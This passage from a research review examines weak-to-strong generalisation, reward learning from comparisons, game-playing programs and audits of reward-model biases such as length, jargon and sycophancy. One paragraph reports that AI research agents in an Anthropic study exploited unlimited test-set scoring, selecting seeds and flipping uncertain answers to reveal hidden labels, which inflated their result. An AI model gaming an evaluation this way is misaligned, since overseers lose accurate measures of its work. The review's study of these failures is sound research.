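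In the theorem, the student surpasses the judge because it keeps other knowledge that the specialised judge never had. The theorem explains how imperfect labels can draw out a concept, but it doesn't guarantee that the student finds the direction more accurately than the judge's error allows. It therefore doesn't explain why the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments beat their judges at the judges' own tasks. It also doesn't cover the student's last layer, which combines the units into a score. A judge whose direction tilts slightly toward length could pass that tilt on to the student.

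### Which of the judge's errors the student inherits

Suppose a judge labels 30 per cent of examples wrongly. If the errors are random, the student can average them out. But if an equally accurate judge makes all its errors on the longest texts, the student can learn to reverse the answer when the text is long and reproduce every mistake.

Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random errors on a set of science questions. They built judges from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could predict their answers exactly. Students trained on these judges' labels barely improved on the judges, but students trained on labels with random errors at the same rate became much more accurate than their labels. When the researchers added random errors to a predictable judge's labels, the student averaged out the noise and kept the systematic errors, recovering roughly the judge's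 original accuracy.

They also took the correct labels on the language datasets and reversed some of them by different rules, always matching the error rate of a real weak judge. PGR varied widely with the rule. When they reversed the labels on the longest examples, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors. With random reversals, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The experiment tested the length of texts being classified rather than the length of answers in preference pairs, but it suggests that a judge's bias toward length would be among the easiest errors to pass on.

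For a simpler kind of student, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact rule. The student fits the labels as closely as it can using a fixed set of patterns, and the errors are average squared errors. Part of the judge's error is made up of patterns the student can represent, and the rest is not. Then

student's error = A + representable part of the judge's error

where A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student beats the judge when the part it cannot represent is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the judges have the same average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if, for instance, A were 2 and the judge's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1. The student does well if it can represent only the small part, and badly if it can represent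 only the large one.

A capable language model can easily represent length, confidence and agreement with the user. By this rule, greater capacity helps the student by lowering A but also lets it inherit a wider range of errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not converge to the right answer however much data it has. Li and Cai also construct two situations, one where a judge helps the student and one where the same judge harms it. The judges and the student give the same outputs on every input in both, so distinguishing the situations requires some correct labels.

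The similarity between judge and student can be measured in advance, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that it predicts how much the student will gain. Students benefit from judges whose strengths complement their own. The paper also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, which could make such judges harder to find.

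### From one preference dataset to another

A student may also learn what earned a good label in one dataset without learning what people want more generally. Le and colleagues tested this with three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Judges with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters labelled one dataset for students with 8 billion. The researchers then tested each student on that dataset and on the other two of the same kind.

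They also tried a remedy called representation anchoring. During training, they kept a frozen copy of the starting model and penalised the student for the squared distance between its last-layer activations and the copy's on the words of the answer. This restrains the student's internal representations, unlike the drift penalty in preference training, which acts on its output.

The table gives the student's accuracy minus the judge's, in percentage points, for the helpfulness datasets. Results for the two unseen datasets are in the order HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful, UltraFeedback, omitting the training dataset.

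| Student and training data | Same dataset, plain | Same dataset, anchored | Unseen datasets, plain | Unseen datasets, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | +3.6 | +1.5, +4.8 | +8.2, +7.9 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | +3.1 | +3.4 | +4.6, +5.0 | +2.1, +5.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | +1.7 | +2.3 | +5.8, +0.6 | +6.0, +4.4 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | +0.3 | 0.0, +0.2 | −2.6, +4.7 |
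| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | +0.5 | +2.8 | +5.6, +5.2 | +9.0, +5.7 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | −0.4 | +0.9 | +3.6, +1.4 | +3.3, +3.1 |

Students' success on their training dataset predicted their success on other datasets poorly. The student with the PGR of 15, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, scored 0.4 points below its judge on Anthropic Harmless. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons among four methods, but the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring than without it.

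A gain in the table can be large because the judge did badly on the unseen dataset, so the distance to the ceiling is more informative. On unseen datasets, plain students fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on average. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels, and anchoring reduced that share to 0.23. The other 5.2 points remained even when the student learned from correct labels on its training dataset. Most of the failure to transfer therefore comes from differences between the datasets, which vary in prompts, answer styles and labeller preferences. The experiment does not separate these causes.

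The Llama student was an instruction-tuned model, so its starting representations reflected earlier training on how to answer users. Anchoring may preserve the effects of that training as well as general knowledge. In a test with this student, the weakest of three anchoring penalties worked best, and an even weaker one might have done better.

An unfamiliar dataset can also be a problem for the judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a judge trained on ordinary photographs label corrupted ones. The student did worse than the judge on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. In their remedy, the student first learns from examples on which several judges all agree, then adjusts each judge's weight as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate judge without seeing any correct labels. If all the judges shared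 a bias, however, the method would treat their agreement as evidence that the biased labels were correct.

### Deciding when to overrule the judge

When the student is better than the judge, training can give some weight to the student's own answers. Burns and colleagues did this with an extra confidence loss, which rounds the student's current answer to 1 ("correct") or 0 ("incorrect") and mixes it with the judge's label. If the judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.6, the student's answer rounds to 0, and the student gets three quarters of the weight, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15. For the weakest judge and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

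Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead discard labels that are probably wrong. They train a small network, the trust function, to estimate from the judge's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They train it on an exam with known answers, then use it to select labels on other exams. In the multiple-choice example, the student reached 73.7 per cent with the selected labels, 69.3 per cent with randomly chosen ones and 73.8 per cent with correct ones. Of eight combinations of judge and student, five gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels, and one gave better results.

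The trust function needs correct answers from a related task, and it worked worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. For chat preferences, the closest thing to a correct answer is another person's choice. If the people who labelled both datasets favour long answers, a trust function trained on one dataset would probably fail to filter out that bias in the other.

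In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how far AI agents could improve such methods on their own. The judge had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. On chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

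The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set also guided their search. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed their answers to the test examples they were least sure of and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably too high, although the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets. In coding, agents also grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and found out which groups were more often correct. The same kind of shortcut can arise when one model supplies all the chosen answers.

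The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of chat preferences. This method had a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiments. At production scale, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The method treats the judge's label as evidence and combines it with the student's initial preference. Suppose a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time prefers answer A, while the student's starting model gives B a 90 per cent chance of being better. The odds for A are then (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.26, so the probability of A is 21 per cent and the method overrules the judge. If the starting model gives B only a 52 per cent chance, the probability of A is 68 per cent and the method keeps the judge's label.

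On the production data, the starting model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have produced a clearer preference, but that preference may not be a good one. If the starting model strongly favours confident answers, for example, this method will override the labels of a judge who does not.

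### When the judge is a person

A small model's errors may not resemble a person's. Small models often fail because a question is too hard for them, and their mistakes can be erratic enough for a student to average out. People may also share misconceptions or favour an answer that flatters them, and a model trained on human writing has seen many examples of both. Burns and colleagues therefore expect future models to be better at predicting their human judges than the students in their experiments were at predicting small models.

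They tested an extreme version by adding a remark to every question that someone thinks the answer is correct or incorrect, matching the judge's verdict. The student could now predict the label by agreeing with the remark. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, PGR had reached about 0.8 on the original questions but was only 0.05 on these. This resembles sycophancy, since the student learned to repeat an opinion in the prompt when it could have worked out the answer.

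Pretraining may have made these tests easier in another way. The students had read human text about many of the tasks, so weak labels could draw out knowledge that people had already written down. If a model has abilities beyond any human's, it may hold the knowledge behind them in a form that is harder to draw out. The AlexNet image experiment partly addresses this concern because its students had seen no labels before the experiment, but people can easily classify those images.

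For preferences, even the ceiling depends on human judgement. The correct labels in the ChatGPT task were people's choices, so a PGR of 1 would mean that the student predicts those choices as well as a model trained on them directly. If the labellers favoured long answers too much, the ceiling model would probably learn to do so too. A student whose small judge lacked that preference would then have a lower PGR, even if the student was closer to what the trainers wanted.

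## Games and simulated tasks with a known score

Games avoid this problem because the score depends on the rules, not on anyone's taste. A program that learns from weak players and then beats them has surpassed its data. If its learned reward rises while its game score falls, it has extrapolated something other than skill at the game. Many game-playing programs also start from random play, so their final skill cannot come from earlier training, as Tülu's could. But the score does not show why a program improved, and a program can beat the players it learned from for reasons that have little to do with comparisons.

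### Learning from a player's choices

*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1988) taught a neural network to play backgammon from recordings of games in which Tesauro played both sides. A roll of the dice usually allows about 20 moves, and Tesauro treated the move he had chosen as better than each of the others. Scoring every possible move by hand would have taken too long, and he thought that experts do not naturally think in scores.

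The network compares two positions that a player could reach from the same roll. It has two matching halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the numbers. A network that ranks A above B and B above C therefore always ranks A above C. Current reward models work in much the same way. In the version Tesauro tested, each number was just a weighted sum of 289 inputs describing the board.

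Tesauro trained a separate network for each of five types of position. In the largest and hardest category, the network picked the same move as he did 65 per cent of the time. An earlier network, trained to predict a numerical score for each move, matched his choice 58 per cent of the time, though it had more than 20 times as many weights.

| Opponent | Games won by the earlier network | Games won by the comparison network |
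|---|---|---|
| Gammontool, a commercial program | 59% of 500 | 64% of 2,000 |
| Tesauro | about 35% of 100 | 42% of 400 |

The win over Gammontool does not show extrapolation, because Tesauro, who taught the network, was probably also stronger than Gammontool. The network won 42 per cent of 400 games against Tesauro himself, about three standard errors below an even score, so it had not caught up with him. The network used Gammontool's evaluation for races, in which the two sides have already passed each other, so the match with Gammontool mainly tested the rest of the game.

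A network that copied Tesauro perfectly would have won half its games against him. To win more, it would have needed to average out his occasional slips, and even then it would have kept his habitual mistakes. A weighted sum also cannot capture all of an expert's judgement, because it gives each feature the same weight whatever else is on the board. Tesauro tried adding a hidden layer, which can let a feature's value depend on the others, but it did not help and he could not explain why.

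### Learning from results

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a later program that learned without a teacher. TD-Gammon plays both sides of a game, always choosing the move after which it expects the best outcome. After each move, it adjusts its earlier estimates toward its latest one. At the end of the game, it adjusts them toward the actual result. The rule for changing the network's weights is

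change = α × (new estimate − previous estimate) × sum over earlier positions k of λ^(t−k) × gradient of estimate k

Here t is the current time step, α sets the size of the change, and the gradient shows how each weight affects an estimate. λ controls how much a correction affects the estimates for earlier positions. If White's estimated chance of winning rises from 60 to 70 per cent, the network raises its estimate for the position before the move. With λ at 0.5, the position before that counts half as much in the update. Every estimate therefore depends on who eventually won, through the estimates that follow it.

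The program played about as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 training games, with 40 hidden units and only the raw board as input. Tesauro had trained Neurogammon on expert games, and it won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The new program became much stronger when Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features. He then tested successive versions against some of the world's best players.

| Version | Games | Net result |
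|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | Lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 | 38 | Lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | 40 | Lost by 1 point |

Version 2.0 had more training and looked further ahead, so these results do not show how much each change contributed. A few dozen games with dice are also weak evidence of small differences in skill.

The program's opening moves are better evidence that it surpassed the human players of its time. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers. When it played each position to the end thousands of times with different dice, the results supported this choice. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

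A network trained on experts' choices from before this change would have learned to slot, however many games it saw. The experts shared the habit, so averaging their choices would not have removed it. TD-Gammon could correct it because it learned from the results of games.

Self-play does not always work so well. In games without dice, a program may keep returning to a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works when the program plays itself. Tesauro notes that researchers had seen this in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice force the program to explore a wider range of positions.

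### What search adds

Most strong programs for chess and similar games also search through possible moves and replies before judging a position. Search can improve both the training and the play of a program that learns from experts' choices.

*Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes how such training works. The program scores the position after the expert's move and the position after each other legal move. If any of the others scores higher, the program adds the features of the expert's position to its weights and subtracts the average features of the positions that scored higher. If the only difference between them is an extra pawn on the expert's side, the weight on pawns rises.

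Suppose an expert declines to capture a pawn because the opponent would then take a rook. If a program looks only one move ahead, the pawn appears to be free, so the program learns from the expert's choice to value pawns less. If it searches three moves deep, it compares the positions after the exchange and learns to value rooks more. The depth of the search therefore affects which direction the program learns from the same expert choice.

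Search can help a game-playing program beat the experts it learned from even if it judges positions no better than they do, because search applies that judgement to hundreds of thousands of positions that a person would never have time to consider. Such a win would not show that the learned score had extrapolated beyond the experts' preferences.

According to Tseng and colleagues, Tesauro used comparison training to tune some of the weights in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kunihito Hoki used the same method for Bonanza, which won the 2006 world computer championship in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Most top shogi programs later adopted it.

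DeepChess, which Omid David, Nathan Netanyahu and Lior Wolf introduced in 2016, also learned to compare positions, but from the results of games. In each training pair, one position came from a game White won and the other from a game White lost. These labels are noisy, because a player can win from a bad position, but they do not depend on which moves an expert prefers.

| Program | What decided the label | How it used search |
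|---|---|---|
| 1988 backgammon network | Tesauro's own moves | Scored the position after each legal move |
| TD-Gammon | Results of games against itself | Looked further ahead from version 2.0 |
| Deep Blue (some weights) | Experts' moves | Deep search in training and play |
| Bonanza | Experts' moves | Deep search in play |
| DeepChess | Results of recorded games | The network compared positions during the search |

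Tseng and colleagues separated the effect of better weights from the effect of search. They trained a Chinese chess program on a million positions from strong players' games, using three-move searches. It then won 86.6 per cent of its games against a version with the same features and thinking time but hand-tuned weights. The training improved the weights, but neither version played the experts whose moves supplied the labels, so the result does not show that the program surpassed them.

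### Outplaying weak players by imitating them

A program can surpass its sources without any comparisons. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in written records of online chess games. The records contained only the moves and final results, not the board or the rules. No label marked one move as better than another, so this is imitation, as in supervised finetuning.

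The researchers trained three chess models on games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish so that the researchers could calculate the model's rating. The first two models reached about 1,500, but only when the sampling temperature was close to zero. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move as often as it predicts the players would, and near zero it almost always chooses the move it predicts is most likely.

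Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the players are equally likely to have faced every position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of them, because its expected result in each position is the average of theirs. Under the usual definition, temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so at low temperature the imitator takes something like a majority vote. Suppose the best move has a probability of 40 per cent. Lowering the temperature makes that move more likely if the other 60 per cent is spread evenly over six different mistakes, but less likely if all the players who go wrong make the same mistake.

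| Temperature | Best move chosen, six different mistakes | Best move chosen, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Here the vote sets the direction, steering the model away from moves that most players avoid. The vote makes play worse when most players share a mistake, and it cannot select a good move that hardly anyone plays. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results give no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised. TD-Gammon's achievement was different because it departed from expert openings.

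Averaged across positions, the low temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions the gain was over five percentage points. The researchers think a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make one serious blunder, so avoiding blunders in a few positions could matter a great deal.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' errors were too similar. In positions common enough to measure, mostly openings and endgames, their moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. This evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change the variety of moves while keeping the players' skill constant. A small model that has to track the pieces from text alone may also struggle to play much above 1,500, whoever it imitates.

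### When the sources know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this averaging of errors from two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They test all three with simulated experts who write about a fictional world, so the researchers know which statements are true.

Skill denoising, or averaging out errors, worked even with very poor experts. Each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, though real people's errors are rarely so independent. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at low temperature.

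In skill selection, the model gains because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about medicine 30 per cent of the time, and a doctor the reverse. Each is right 60 per cent of the time overall. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitator will be right 78 per cent of the time on both subjects, even at temperature 1. If they write equally often about both subjects, the advantage disappears. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, an imitator can beat both in this way only if the better expert on a question also tends to write more about it. In their simulations, models became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

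Skill generalisation requires combining facts known by different experts. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know the currency used there. A model trained on both experts' writing named the currency correctly on 34 per cent of such questions, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 per cent right.

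Preference data can contain all three opportunities, but each depends on a property that the labels do not guarantee. A confident mistake that most judges like will win the vote. If the people who know least about a subject label the most answers about it, their labels will pull the model toward their mistakes.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that uses comparisons to outperform poor demonstrations in Atari games. T-REX starts with 12 recordings of play, ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model on pairs of short clips, so that the clip from the higher-ranked recording gets the higher total score. A new agent, without access to the recordings, then learns to play by maximising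 this reward.

The recordings came from partly trained agents. In one set of experiments, the true game score determined their ranking. In another, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. The results below come from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by people | People's accuracy |
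|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games with rankings based on the true score, and in five with people's rankings. Label accuracy does not explain where it failed. T-REX did well in Beam Rider, where people agreed with the true score only 63 per cent of the time, but failed in Pong, where they agreed with it 80 per cent of the time.

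The Space Invaders results are good evidence that the reward model extrapolated in the right direction. Of the screens the researchers checked, the model gave the highest reward to one with every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, even though none of the recordings showed a player destroying every alien.

The researchers helped the reward model find this direction by hiding the on-screen score and remaining lives, so that it could not read them. They also chose the clips so that the one from the better game never began earlier in play than the one from the worse game. This avoided misleading pairs and encouraged the model to reward progress through the game, which means fewer aliens left in Space Invaders and fewer bricks left in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

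In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. All the recorded players lost, and the game ends when one side has 21 points. A losing player who improves usually makes the game longer, but a winning player who improves makes it shorter, so length is a reasonable proxy for skill only up to an even score. The agent's final score of −2 fits this explanation, which the researchers did not test.

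In Q*bert, the agent also achieved a huge score even though the learned reward extrapolated poorly. It earned points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed. The true score shows that the agent surpassed the recordings, but not that the comparisons led it to that trick.

T-REX failed completely in Hero, and it also failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman when trained on recordings of human novices. These games combine a maze with several competing aims, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. Whether an action is good depends on the situation, so extrapolating one simple trend is unlikely to work.

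The simple aim of running forward helped T-REX surpass its recordings in some simulated robot tasks but not all. In one test, the researchers ranked a learning robot's attempts by when it made them, assuming that later attempts were better. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the best of the earliest recordings covered a distance of 12.5, while T-REX reached 46.9 with the true ranking and 51.4 with the ranking by time. The robot kept the crawling style of the recordings but moved faster. An agent trained directly on the true reward reached 199. For the four-legged Ant, T-REX reached only 7.3, compared with 54.6 in the best later recording.

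### Making a ranking by adding mistakes

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a follow-up method that removed the need to rank the recordings by hand. D-REX works in four steps.

1. It trains an agent to imitate a few unranked recordings.
2. It makes the agent take random actions more and more often.
3. It labels clips with fewer random actions as better.
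4. It learns a reward from these pairs and trains a new agent on it.

D-REX extrapolates in a direction set by its assumption that random actions make play worse. It therefore treats anything that becomes rarer as the noise increases as valuable, and anything the noise does not affect as irrelevant. It surpassed the best recording in eight of nine tasks (seven Atari games and two robot tasks).

Brown and colleagues also tested how well an agent would do in the Atari games with one point of reward for every moment it stayed alive.

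| Game | Best recording | D-REX | Reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent rewarded only for staying alive beat the best recording. D-REX scored even higher, so it had probably learned something more, but much of its success in those three games is due to survival being a good proxy for score, as it is in many Atari games. Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are stronger evidence. In Enduro and Seaquest, an agent can stay alive indefinitely by doing nothing, and agents rewarded for survival scored almost no points.

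D-REX could also learn this proxy. In early versions, some agents stayed on the start screen without playing and collected a small reward for each moment. The researchers ruled out this unwanted direction by adding recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last.

They also prove a condition under which an agent trained on a learned reward must outperform the average recording:

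the demonstrator's shortfall > mismatch + 2E / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how much true reward the demonstrator loses compared with the best possible play. The mismatch is how far the new agent's behaviour differs from that best play. E is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ, a number below 1, determines how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and E at 0.01, the last term is 2. The shortfall must then exceed 2 points plus the mismatch, so a worse demonstrator is easier to beat.

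A good fit to the pairs does not guarantee that E is small, because E covers every situation, including those that no recording shows, and different rewards can fit the same pairs. Brown and colleagues estimate that each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so ten would rule out 99.9 per cent. But every comparison in D-REX is between a recording with less noise and one with more. If random actions reliably reduce whatever a wrong reward measures, thousands of these comparisons may fail to rule it out.

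### High learned reward and low true reward

Tien and colleagues show that this can fail badly even when the data include excellent behaviour. In their Reacher task, a simulated two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward is lower the farther the fingertip is from the target and the more effort the arm uses. The researchers took an agent that was good at the task, added different amounts of randomness to its actions, and labelled pairs of its attempts by their true reward. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and a new agent on the learned reward.

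| Comparisons | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | New agent's true reward | New agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5% |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10% |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.6 on that reward and succeeded 83 per cent of the time. An agent trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun, yet the reward model with the most data scored it 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the first agent. The reward model greatly overvalued this behaviour, so better training on the same learned reward would not have helped.

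The spinning came from what the researchers call a distractor feature, an input that has no effect on the true reward. In the data, joint speed was very weakly correlated with higher reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. At the speeds in the recordings, this weight hardly affected the ranking, so the model still ranked new pairs accurately. But the agent spun so fast that speed outweighed distance from the target in the learned reward. When the researchers removed all the distractor features, performance improved greatly.

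A few wrong labels also did harm. The researchers simulated a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula and so sometimes picks the worse of two similar attempts. In one set of experiments, fewer than 3 per cent of the labels were wrong, yet the agent performed much worse, even though the reward model remained accurate on new pairs. T-REX, by contrast, had tolerated having about 15 per cent of pairs mislabelled with a simulated hopping robot. Distractor features may explain part of the difference, since Tien and colleagues found that noise and distractors together did especially serious damage.

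Missing information also caused failures. In the feeding task, the researchers hid the inputs that showed where the food was. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model had those inputs. An agent trained on the true reward with the same inputs hidden still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the failure came from the reward model, which needed the inputs to learn what the judge's preferences were based on.

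HalfCheetah helps reconcile these failures with T-REX's success. When Tien and colleagues trained a reward model on at least 7,140 HalfCheetah comparisons, the learned reward broadly agreed with the true one. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. Going faster is always better, so a reward model that extends this trend beyond the data will be right. In Reacher, the arm has to stop at a target, so extending a trend that helps it get there can make it overshoot.

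Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the range of the recorded behaviour, but performance became even worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well. They suggest collecting new comparisons as the agent learns. In Reacher, a judge could then compare fast spinning with reaching the target. The original data lacked this comparison because none of the recorded arms had spun that fast.

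## Audits of preference data and reward models

Researchers can examine the labels and the reward model before a student trains on them, even though a conversation has no score like the one in Pong. In the simplest audit, they count how often a trait appears in the chosen and the rejected answers. If lists are more common in the chosen answers, that does not prove the labelers preferred lists, because answers with lists may also be more complete. For a more controlled audit, researchers change a single trait in an answer and have people, a reward model or a model judge compare the two versions. A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to pick the better answer.

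### Five traits, one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used both methods on length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. The sycophancy questions revealed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the trait, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and ignored the original answer, so that general effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, would appear in both.

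Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority judgment was used. For most pairs, these judges were crowd workers. For the vagueness pairs, the questions concerned technical research, and the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

| Added trait | People prefer the version with it | Reward models prefer it | Change in reward models' rate after the repair described below |
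|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | −10.0 points |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often than people | −7.9 |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −15.2 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −25.8 |
| Vagueness | much less often than reward models | about 61% | −29.8 |

The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs overall, on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and on only 12.6 per cent for structure. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A developer who labels pairs with a model judge may therefore introduce a preference for flattery that neither these people nor these reward models had.

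Some of the pairs differed in more than the named trait. GPT-4o was instructed to make answers vague by touching briefly on a wider range of topics, and the published example reads like a list of headed topics. Reward models that give higher scores to lists or broad coverage would choose it for that reason. GPT-4o was also instructed to write the jargon version for technically proficient readers, but general crowd workers judged it.

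The 50 per cent figure for sycophancy also needs care, because the published agreement rates imply that the three people were unanimous on only about a fifth of the sycophancy pairs, less than the quarter expected if each had chosen at random. They seem to have been nearly indifferent or to have had different tastes, so there was hardly a stable majority for a reward model to match. The reward models' 40.6 per cent disagreement with people on this trait is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

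Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted the traits in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one of the two answers had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. On the altered pairs, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data.

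Part of this difference arises because a reward model's scores are deterministic. If labellers favour jargon 54.4 per cent of the time, a reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the jargon version slightly higher every time, if the two versions were otherwise identical. But this cannot explain why the reward model favoured the traits when people slightly disfavoured them.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per trait. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for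 sycophancy, though changes this small could be chance. Because the answer with the added trait is always the rejected one, the training lowers the trait's score even where the reward model already agreed with people or favoured the trait less than they did.

### Hedges and stated confidence

In an early audit of confidence, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024, *Relying on the Unreliable*) used the small reward model DeBERTa-v3 to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying the replies' opening words. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies a more than 99% chance that the plain one is preferred.

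The preference datasets behind this reward model had a much weaker lean against hedging. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. A lean of this size corresponds to a score gap of well under half a point, so most of the 5.9 points must have come from something other than the annotators' average taste. The test replies were much shorter than most training answers, which may have made the scores more extreme.

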